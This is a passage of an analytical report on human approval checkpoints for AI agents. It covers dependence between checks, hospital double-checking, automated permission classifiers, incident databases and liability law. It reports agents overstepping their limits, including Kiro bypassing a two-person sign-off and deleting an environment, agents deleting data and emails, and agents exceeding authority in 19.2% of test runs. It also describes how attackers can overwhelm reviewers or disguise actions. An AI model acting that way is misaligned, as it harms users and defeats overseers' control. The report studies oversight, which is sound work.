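Dependence between checks raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each check misses very few errors. At k = 0.2, low dependence raises the joint miss rate by a fifth, from 4% to 4.8%. If each check missed one error in a thousand, two independent checks would miss one in a million, but with low dependence they would miss about 51 in a million. Anyone who multiplies two small miss rates should therefore ask how they know the checks are independent.

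### Where the weights came from

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that these weights had no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used the same numbers for over forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate a from an experiment in which students operated a simplified nuclear power plant simulator and raised the reactor's power from 2% to 50%. They looked at pairs of steps in the procedure and counted how many students failed the first step (w) and how many failed both (m). Rearranging the general formula gives:

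a = (m − wk) ÷ (w(1 − k))

For one pair, five of 15 students failed the first step and one of those five also failed the second. With k = 0.001, that gives a dependence of about 20%. Across the eight published pairs, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%.

These estimates are preliminary and rest on very few students. One of the 100% results comes from a single student who failed both steps. Every published pair of steps had at least one student who failed both, and at most about five students failed the first step of any pair, so an estimate could hardly have been much below 20%.

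The choice of k also affects the estimated dependence. Yang and Park took the value 0.001 from another method because they assumed that the failure rates in their own data already included some dependence. But a third of the students failed one of the steps, which suggests that it was simply hard. For the pair that ended with this step, the estimated dependence is 53% with k at 0.001, but it would be about 30% with k at a third.

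The students were also carrying out steps, not checking someone else's work, so we can't use their results to get a value for the clerk and the supervisor. But the shop could use the same method itself, by planting false refunds in both queues and counting how many the clerk missed and how many of those the supervisor also missed.

### Why two people miss the same error

SPAR-H is a simpler method than THERP and borrows its dependence levels. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence to a shared mindset. They say that someone who has misunderstood a situation will keep making errors that fit the misunderstanding until new information makes them reconsider. A different crew or a long delay may help, but neither guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share a belief.

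Whaley and Kelly give the example of a nuclear plant accident in which the reactor loses coolant. Operators might at first disbelieve the instruments showing the level dropping, but later the pumps would begin to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between the first failure and the later response at zero because the alarms would force the operators to think again.

The kind of error matters as well. If the shop's clerk understands a refund but clicks the wrong button, the supervisor is no more likely than usual to miss the error. But if the clerk believes a customer's faked photograph, the supervisor may well believe it too, unless she also sees something that contradicts it, such as a delivery record.

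When people check the same work one after another, SPAR-H requires the analyst to assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third or fourth, unless there is a good reason for a lower level. Whaley and Kelly limit this rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder, particularly when they know and trust each other. Suppose three reviewers at the shop worked that way, each with a usual miss rate of 20%. Under the rule, their joint miss rate would be 0.2 × 0.314 × 0.6, or about 3.8%, compared with 0.8% if they were independent.

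Checkers sometimes make the same error even when they work separately. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, cites a finding that 10–15% of errors in typed data remain when two people type the same data and a computer compares the results. For example, both typists may misread the same unclear character.

Nakata also describes a "yes bias" in checklists. Most things people check at work are fine, so they get used to ticking "yes". He recommends asking for something the checker can't guess. For example, a form could have people record how bright a light is instead of whether it is on. The shop's approval screen could have the supervisor enter the amount the customer originally paid, which she would have to look up in the order record. She would then also see the correct amount, which might be wrong in the clerk's summary.

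### A person and an automated check on the same commands

The mistakes of a person and a piece of software may be less dependent on each other than those of two people, who are more likely to share a mindset. Anthropic's study of paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, provides data to test this, because Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands. It published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

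| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that the automated check missed. If the human and automated checks had been independent, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

The formula that Yang and Park used gives the degree of dependence. People's overall miss rate was 910 ÷ 1,053, or 86.4%, and their miss rate on the 116 commands was 110 ÷ 116, or 94.8%:

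a = (0.948 − 0.864) ÷ (1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.62

That is slightly above THERP's "high" level. The key cell has only six commands, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and software.

The testers added little mainly because they approved so many dangerous commands, and less because the two checks were dependent. The automated check alone missed 11.0% of these commands, and the two together missed 10.4%. Even if the checks had been fully independent, they would together have missed 9.5%.

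The result also depends on which check comes first. Of the 910 commands that people approved, the automated check missed 110, or 12.1%, only slightly more than its usual 11.0%. Calculated in that order, the dependence is about 0.01, although both figures come from the same table. People missed nearly every command, while the software missed only a few unusually hard ones, so a person's approval barely helps predict whether the software will catch a command. Any dependence figure therefore needs to be reported with the order of the checks.

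Anthropic compared the two checks on the same commands but did not run them in sequence, and the testers didn't know what the automated check had decided. If they had known that software had already approved a command, they might have looked at it less carefully, which would increase the dependence between the two checks. But they might have looked more carefully if the software had handled the routine prompts and left them with only a few.

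How the checks are connected matters as much as how dependent they are on each other. The 10.4% figure holds only if either check can stop a command on its own. The software might instead send the commands it flags to a person, who can let them through. It would flag 937 of the 1,053 commands and miss the other 116. If people responded as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the flagged commands, so 916 would go ahead in total, slightly more than if people had reviewed every command without the software.

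People would probably refuse more often if the prompt explained why the software had flagged the command. Still, the calculation is a reason to make some blocks final. In auto mode, the automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Another option is to improve an existing check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out what Anthropic's classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks differ from the commands in the tester study, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but giving one check better information seems to have helped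 considerably more than adding an inattentive person would.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used a second human check for decades. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out what the patient should get without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares the answer, perhaps by saying "This is 5 ml of paracetamol, can you check it?"

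In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail that it had to be independent. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%).

For medicines that required a double-check, the researchers found about 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 that were not. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, and one dose could involve several. After they adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

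The result was different when nurses chose whether to double-check. Policy left them that choice for 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check after the same adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a double-check. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse requests it because she is unsure. But the checks were not assigned at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

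The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few of them. It does show that an organisation can record a second check on nearly every action without getting the kind it asked for. The second nurse usually counted as a checkpoint, since she saw the dose and could refuse it. The policy therefore produced the right number of checkpoints, but they were probably not as independent of each other as intended.

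The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found too little evidence to say that two checks were better than one. Three of its 13 studies were of good quality. One of these found a significant reduction in errors, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

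One randomised simulation had a more encouraging result. Researchers planted errors in a scenario for 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check (33%) found the errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single checking (9%). Two independent checks that each caught 9% of errors would together catch about 17%, so the double-checking pairs did better than independence predicts. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

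A second check also takes time. In Sydney, it took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The researchers estimated that this cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time nurses spent looking for a colleague.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses follow double-checking rules and four on ways to improve this. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse nearby. Nurses also skipped checks they considered unnecessary. When two nurses did check, each could rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses sometimes hesitated to question a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals require independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and provide enough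 staff to carry them out.

An approval screen for an AI agent usually produces a primed check, because it shows the reviewer what the agent wants to do and often why. The shop could make the supervisor's check more independent by first showing her only the customer's complaint and the order record and asking her to enter the refund she thinks is due. Software could then compare her answer with the agent's request and hold the payment if they differed. This would take longer than clicking "Approve", so the shop probably couldn't do it for every refund.

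### Where attention prevents the most harm

Since review time is limited, it makes sense to compare checks by the loss they prevent per minute. For each action, this is the error rate × the loss × the share not reversed × the reduction in the joint miss rate, divided by the time the check takes. The table uses invented figures for the shop. It assumes that 5% of refunds are wrong and that the shop recovers half of the wrong payments, as before. For commands to delete customer records, it assumes that 1% are wrong, that each error costs $50,000, and that the shop can't restore the records in a fifth of cases.

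| Check | Expected loss before the check | Loss prevented | Time | Prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check of a $20 refund | $0.50 | $0.40 | 1 minute | $0.40 |
| First check of a $400 refund | $10 | $8 | 2 minutes | $4 |
| Second check of a $400 refund, high dependence | $2 | $0.80 | 2 minutes | $0.40 |
| First check of a deletion command | $100 | $80 | 5 minutes | $16 |

On these figures, the shop should have someone check the deletion commands first, even though they are rarely wrong. A supervisor who rechecks large refunds prevents no more harm per minute than a clerk who checks small ones, but she would prevent twice as much if her check were independent of the first check.

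The case for asking a person before an irreversible step is that no later check can undo a mistake. In a March submission to NIST, the American standards institute, Anthropic (2026) suggests that agents pause before actions such as deleting a production database or emailing a large distribution list, even if the user's instruction seems to permit them. The signal to pause could come from the model, a separate classifier, or a label on the tool. Anthropic considers none of these fully reliable, because whether an action matters often depends on context the model doesn't have.

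Two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases show how a well-placed checkpoint can still miss the effect. In one, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A checkpoint on the email tool would miss this, so every tool that can send text to someone outside would need one. In the other, an agent works out employees' salaries by combining budgets, job offers and public information, all of which it is allowed to read. A person approving each file would have no reason to refuse any of them, and would do better to review what the agent was about to disclose.

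Reviewing an agent's plan takes one decision instead of the dozens needed to approve each step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent can only read files until the user has reviewed, edited and approved its plan. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgement.

A plan and a later permission prompt give the reviewer different information, so the two checks should be less dependent than two prompts about the same command. The reviewer can learn from the plan that the agent has misunderstood the task, and from the prompt that it has the wrong order number. But if the reviewer misses an error in the plan, every step that follows may be wrong. Anthropic told NIST that plan review works only if the plan is short enough for people to read, and that it doesn't replace approval of individual actions.

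A delay that allows reversal lowers the last term of the formula instead of the joint miss rate. If the shop held large refunds for two days and so reversed 90% of the wrong ones instead of half, its expected loss without any checks would fall from $12,000 to $2,400 a year. That reduction is as large as the one the clerk achieves. If a delay on deletions could similarly reduce the share of lost records from 20% to 2%, checking each deletion command would prevent only $1.60 of loss per minute, and the clerk could spend her time on large refunds instead.

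A delay helps only if someone discovers the error before the delay ends. A customer who is waiting for a missing refund will complain, but one who has received too much may keep quiet. The shop would need to look for overpayments itself, for instance by comparing refunds with the original payments each night. A clerk who looked at the same screen again would probably miss most of the errors she missed the first time. A delay would also annoy customers whose refunds were correct.

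Software can check every small, routine refund without getting tired, which leaves people more time for the rest. Anthropic told NIST that systems need "different kinds of controls operating together, not more of any single kind". For example, a spending limit stops a refund that is too large, whatever the agent or the clerk decided, but it can't detect a correct amount going to the wrong account. A rule that refunds must return to the card that paid would catch that error but miss an inflated amount within the limit. The two rules miss mostly different errors.

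Some human review of routine actions is still useful. If nobody looks at refunds under $50, the shop doesn't know how often they are wrong. A clerk who reviewed a random one in twenty would see 45 of the 900 each month. She would stop few errors, but she might notice a pattern, such as a large refund split into small ones. Her results would also give the shop an error rate to use in the formula.

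### Should a person approve every action?

A rule that a person must approve every action is simple to state and to audit. It raises the minimum count to at least one if people meet all four conditions of the checkpoint test, and unlike a selective rule, it doesn't require anyone to predict which actions are dangerous. Under a selective rule, if the software that chooses actions for review overlooks a tenth of the dangerous ones, even a perfect reviewer can't stop more than 90% of them. Yan's experiment also gives some support to requiring approval for every action, since the people who reviewed everything refused more of the unwanted actions than those who had written rules to reduce their prompts.

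Anthropic argued in February 2026 that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. In its submission to NIST, it added that approving every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, since the person might as well do the task herself.

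Anthropic sells agents that such a rule would slow down, and its evidence is weaker than its conclusion. It found that experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, but it did not show that they prevent more harm. The users were also mostly writing software, which people can test before release. Anthropic acknowledges that the same shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In the submission, it called approval of individual actions "an important backstop", but five months later it made an automated check the default for many of its coding customers.

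An international group of more than 100 contributors, who published shared AI safety priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, reached a similar position. They consider it impossible for people to approve every action as agents do longer and more complex tasks, so they recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also cite Singapore's framework for AI agents, which lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user.

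The group warns that attackers might flood a reviewer with prompts until she stops reading them, or give her a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Requiring approval for every action would make the first attack easier, because the reviewer would already be used to constant prompts. The group's agreement with Anthropic is not entirely independent evidence, because its contributors included Anthropic employees and it relied partly on Anthropic's research into approval fatigue and how people use agents.

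Much of the disagreement is about how quickly extra prompts wear people out, which makes a large difference in the shop example. If the clerk reviews only the 100 large refunds each month and catches 80% of the wrong ones, she prevents $800 of losses. If she reviews all 1,000 refunds, she could prevent up to $1,450 by catching every wrong one, so reviewing everything prevents more only if her catch rate stays above about 55%. The testers' catch rate fell by roughly 70% over a long session. A fall of that size would take the clerk from 80% to about 24%, and she would prevent only about $350 while reviewing ten times as many refunds.

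That fall may not apply to her, since fatigue may not explain all of it, and she could take breaks or share the work with a colleague. If an agent takes ten actions a day, having a person approve each one may be reasonable. If it takes thousands, the same rule would probably still count as one checkpoint, but the person would check very little.

The Singapore group suggests starting with stricter approval and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. Even if the clerk thoroughly checks 300 refunds and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. If she approves them by reflex, the 300 approvals aren't evidence that the agent is reliable. Changing the agent's model or tools would also make the old results less relevant, so the shop would have to keep checking a sample of refunds after it stopped requiring approval for the rest.

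## What incident records show about distance and harm

If human checkpoints prevent harm, agents should cause more of it when fewer people stand between their output and its effects. Public incident records can't test this on their own, because they cover only actions that went wrong or nearly did and seldom show who approved them. A researcher would need to know how many actions went ahead with zero, one or two checkpoints, how many in each group caused harm, and how risky the actions were to begin with. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned similar actions to different numbers of checkpoints.

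### The main collections

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Another collection, AIAAIC, also includes controversies over algorithms and automation. The OECD's monitor groups news reports about AI incidents and hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three collections into a set of 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of which came from the OECD monitor.

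Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found 695 incidents involving agents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, using a broad definition of "agent" that includes chatbots. They report that neither collection records how independently an agent was working, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the outcome. (The AI Incident Database does have an optional set of labels that includes a judgement of autonomy.)

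Wang and colleagues therefore went back to the original news reports, but these rarely described approval requirements consistently enough to code, so they used only two bands. In 453 incidents the user was involved in each thing the agent contributed, and in the other 242 the agent led the work. The second band includes both agents whose users approved a plan beforehand and agents whose users only saw a summary afterwards, so the bands cannot be converted into checkpoint counts.

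In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 were in the high-autonomy band. This fits the idea that distance makes harm harder to prevent, but the pattern is close to true by definition, since a person involved at every step usually has a chance to step in.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to counting human checkpoints. Their coding scheme classifies each incident by who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed, from nobody to a person who used the system as a tool. An organisation counts as "in the loop" only if a person reviews each case, and the person harmed never counts. The scheme doesn't cover whether the reviewer had enough information or time. The researchers used AI models to assign the labels and released them with the data, but their paper is about whether companies had warned investors of such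 risks. Others could use the labels to count harmful incidents at each level, but not harmless actions.

Perez studied what stopped harmful systems and found that nothing did in 972 of 1,213 incidents (80%). This is weak evidence of missing checkpoints, because interrupting a running system is closer to monitoring, and an action that a reviewer refused would rarely get into the database. The incidents were also difficult to code. The two AI models Perez used to code them agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible.

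Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and its summary doesn't explain how it found the cases or what it counted as a case. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which harmed someone. Their employer also sells agent security, but they publish their inclusion rules and require a source and a quotation for every record. Researchers could use Cyera's cases to find individual incidents, but they would need to check each one against its original source before counting it.

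### A coding sheet

Since the collections don't record checkpoints, the following sheet is a working proposal for coding an incident from its sources:

1. **Designed count:** how many people were meant to approve the action, including through a written instruction that no software enforced.
2. **Operated count:** how many checkpoints were active on the path the action took.
3. **Specific approval:** whether anyone approved this particular action, even if that person does not count as a checkpoint.
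4. **Time to damage:** how long the harmful action took.
5. **Reversal:** whether anyone undid the effect, with any lasting losses noted separately.

A coder should enter "unknown" when the sources conflict or lack the information. Assuming that nobody approved an action because no report mentions an approval would make the operated counts too low.

The table applies the sheet to the incidents from the earlier sections and to one more described by Wang and colleagues. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Production changes normally needed sign-off from two people, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed that rule. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

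| Incident | Designed count | Operated count | Specific approval | Time to damage | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 0 per trade | 0 | No | 45 minutes of trading | No; over $460 million lost |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | 0 | 0 | Yes, by the trader who made the error | 14 minutes of selling | Trader cancelled unsold orders; $48 million lost |
| Replit, July 2025 | 1, by instruction | 0 | No | Unknown | Data recovered |
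| Kiro, December 2025 | 2 | Probably 0 | Probably not | Unknown | Service restored after 13 hours |
| AI Village email to Pike, December 2025 | 0 | 0 | No | 6 minutes from finding the address to sending | No |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | 1, by instruction | 0 | No | At least 3 minutes | Unknown |
| Blog post about matplotlib maintainer, February 2026 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unknown | Probably 0 | Probably not | 9 seconds | Data recovered; customers' disruption was not |
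| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | 103 seconds | Unknown |

Nine of the 45 entries are unknown and five more are uncertain, although several of these incidents received wide press coverage. Reversal is particularly hard to establish. Wang and colleagues record more than 200 of Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, but the agent's commands had moved emails to the trash.

The designed and operated counts differ in three rows, those for Replit, Amazon and Yue's inbox. In each case, a person was supposed to approve the actions, but this arrangement did not stop them. A researcher who coded only the designed count would conclude that checkpoints had failed to prevent these incidents, when the checkpoints had probably not been operating.

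### Why the table gives no risk rate

The operated count is zero, or probably zero, in eight of the nine rows. This doesn't show that actions without checkpoints are dangerous, because agents also take huge numbers of unchecked actions that harm nobody. Without a count of those actions, we can't calculate how often unchecked actions cause harm.

The harmful actions in public records aren't a fair sample either. News outlets are more likely to report a deleted database than a clerk who refuses a bad refund. Companies also rarely disclose their own failures. They had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' American securities filings. Records may therefore miss both the errors that checkpoints stopped and many of those that got through.

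Even complete records could be misleading, because organisations tend to put more checks on riskier actions. Suppose the online shop's agent pays 10,000 small refunds without approval and 1,000 large ones that a clerk must approve. Large refunds are harder to judge, so the agent gets them wrong more often.

| | Small refunds, no checkpoint | Large refunds, one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
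| Wrong requests | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong requests the clerk stops | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong payments | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong payments per 1,000 requests | 2 | 30 |

In the last row, refunds with a checkpoint go wrong 15 times as often as refunds without one, even though the clerk prevented 70 of the 100 wrong payments that would otherwise have gone out. An incident record would be even less informative, because it would contain only the 50 wrong payments, 60% of which a person had approved. To see the clerk's effect, the shop would have to compare large refunds with and without her review.

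Kumar and colleagues' registry, which was built for agents, labels each record by how independently the agent acted. This allows a real comparison, but one that is misleading in the opposite direction. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, real harm occurred in 8% of those where the agent needed approval and 54% of those where it was fully autonomous.

The two groups of records became public in different ways, so these percentages may be weaker evidence for approval than they seem. Most of the approval records come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness, usually without hurting anyone.

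| How the event became public | Harm where the agent needed approval | Harm where it was fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks, and failures without an attacker | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Within each kind of event, the difference nearly disappears. The 8% and 54% therefore don't show that approval helps, though two real-world records are far too few to show that it makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as an effect of autonomy. They also found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records contained no information on whether a safeguard had worked.

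### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

The closest thing to a comparison from real use is Anthropic's study of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under auto mode's automated check. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on how severe the harm was, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. Harm counted as serious at 7 or above, and as unrequested if the user had not explicitly asked for it. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

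Users' choice of mode alone could produce this gap. Developers who work on production systems have good reason to keep approving commands themselves, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. Their agents would have more opportunities to do damage at level 7, as with the shop's large refunds. But users' choices could also have made auto mode look worse than it is, if less careful developers preferred it or used it for longer sessions with more actions.

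The flagging is a separate problem, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions and don't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Something like this could happen if a blocked command makes a session more likely to be flagged, since the flagged auto mode group would then include more sessions where the check worked and no harm occurred. Anthropic published neither the number of sessions nor the share it flagged in each mode.

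"Manually approved" may also overstate what people approved. Many users had written broad allow-rules, and a command covered by these rules runs without a prompt in a manual session, whereas auto mode checks it. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from actions that no person saw. If so, part of the gap between the groups reflects the difference between an automated check and no check.

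A third group, sessions in which the user had turned off permission checks, would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic gives no harm figure for it. If these sessions had the most harm, that would suggest that some check is better than none, though their users chose that setting too.

Anthropic's study of paid testers avoids the problem of different tasks, but it measured how many dangerous commands people and software would stop, not how much harm followed in real work. Both results favour the automated check and come from the company that sells it.

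### How often agents exceed their authority

A checkpoint can prevent harm only if agents attempt things they shouldn't. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026), a study by researchers from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs.

The study developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Each task specifies what the user asked for and which actions would go too far. One task allows the agent to consult an online forum about a programming error but not to post there. During one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code. The test environment did not block forbidden actions. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software. Another model judged the runs, and a person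 who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its judgements about authority.

The rate at which agents overstepped ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and its setup. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

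The 19.2% is probably higher than the rate at which agents overstep in everyday tasks, because every task in the study came from a known failure or a variation on one and included some pressure to go too far. On the other hand, the judges looked only for forbidden actions listed in advance and would have missed any others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the study can't show what happens when an agent works all night.

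The study reveals a gap in the incident databases. Of the runs in which agents overstepped, 36.6% were on tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. If an agent archives emails without permission and nothing important is lost, there is usually no incident to report, though the same action could do harm in another inbox.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a simulated user they could consult, who refused any proposal that went beyond the original request. In 31.8% of runs, agents consulted this user before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

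The simulated user was not a checkpoint, because the agent decided whether to ask and nothing stopped it from acting before the user answered or after the user refused. The result is therefore not direct evidence for human approval. In about 300 runs, the agent consulted the user and overstepped anyway. The tasks may also explain some of the difference, because a boundary that is easy to notice could make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to cross it.

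Researchers could use the same tasks to run an experiment that incident records can't replace. Software could hold forbidden actions until a real person decided on them in a random half of the runs, and let them through in the other half. The result would depend heavily on how many forbidden actions the reviewers caught. If each overstepping run involved one forbidden action, reviewers who caught 60% of these actions, as Yan's participants did, would reduce the overstepping rate from 19.2% to about 8%. Reviewers who caught 14%, like Anthropic's testers, would reduce it only to about 17%.

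## Who is liable when more or fewer people stood in between

Who has to pay for the errors that reviewers miss is a question of law, which experiments on reviewers cannot answer. Liability seldom depends on the number of people between a system and its effects. Courts more often ask whether a person knew enough and could have acted differently, and in contract law it may not matter whether a person was involved at all. The clearest cases so far concern a car, an airline's chatbot and a cryptocurrency exchange, so applying them to agents built on language models takes some guesswork.

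### Negligence and the chain of causation

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, breached that duty, and so caused her loss. To prove causation, she must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the two are linked closely enough for liability to be fair. American lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. It usually depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen harm of that general kind.

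Only some later human acts break this chain of causation. Suppose a developer sells the online shop an agent that often misreads requests, and the agent proposes a command that would delete every customer's saved address. The screen shows this clearly, and the clerk has no time limit. If she notices the error and approves the command anyway because she is angry with her employer, a court would probably treat her decision as the cause. If she approves it without reading because the last two hundred prompts were harmless, the developer could have expected her mistake, and her approval probably would not break the chain.

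Both versions have one checkpoint, so the quality of a person's involvement is what matters in negligence. A second approver who also clicked by reflex would not release the developer from liability, but would only add another person to share the fault.

Research on approval habits may weaken the developer's position further. Anthropic has reported that users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so a developer who relies on a prompt as the only protection would struggle to argue that a careless approval was unforeseeable. This inference rests on general principles, not on a court decision. Many losses from agents would also fall outside negligence, because courts restrict claims for purely financial loss.

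### Fault shared with a supervising driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, turned on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

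Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. McGee's role was therefore to monitor the car, and there were no human checkpoints between Autopilot's output and the car's movements. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School.

The claims that reached the jury included strict product liability, which requires a defect but not carelessness. The argument about causation was much the same as in negligence. Tesla said that McGee alone had caused the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) rejected that argument in the order that sent the case to trial, because an injury can have several proximate causes. A defect has to be a substantial cause, but it need not be the only or main one.

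Much of the plaintiffs' case was that Autopilot's design had made the driver worse at supervising it. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, but could restore it by putting the car in park and setting off again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Data from the car showed that he took two and a half minutes on average to reset the system.

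The plaintiffs' expert argued that a one-week suspension of Autopilot would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have paid attention to avoid the suspension or have lost Autopilot and been driving the car himself. Tesla called this speculation, although it has since introduced such a suspension. Judge Beth Bloom accepted that no design could guarantee that McGee would leave his phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not need certainty to take the question to a jury.

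They also argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. Tesla intended its steering function for highways with a centre divider and limited access, but this road had cross traffic and no divider. Tesla replied that the driver is responsible for deciding where to use it. The judge noted that Tesla already prevented drivers from using these functions with a door open or a seatbelt unfastened, so it had not left every safety decision to drivers.

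Because Tesla bore 33% of the fault, it owes about $42.6 million of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. McGee's larger share of the fault did not reduce that amount, because punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would leave punitive damages of about $128 million. The appeal appears to be pending, so the verdict may not stand. Even if it does, a jury's percentages don't bind other courts.

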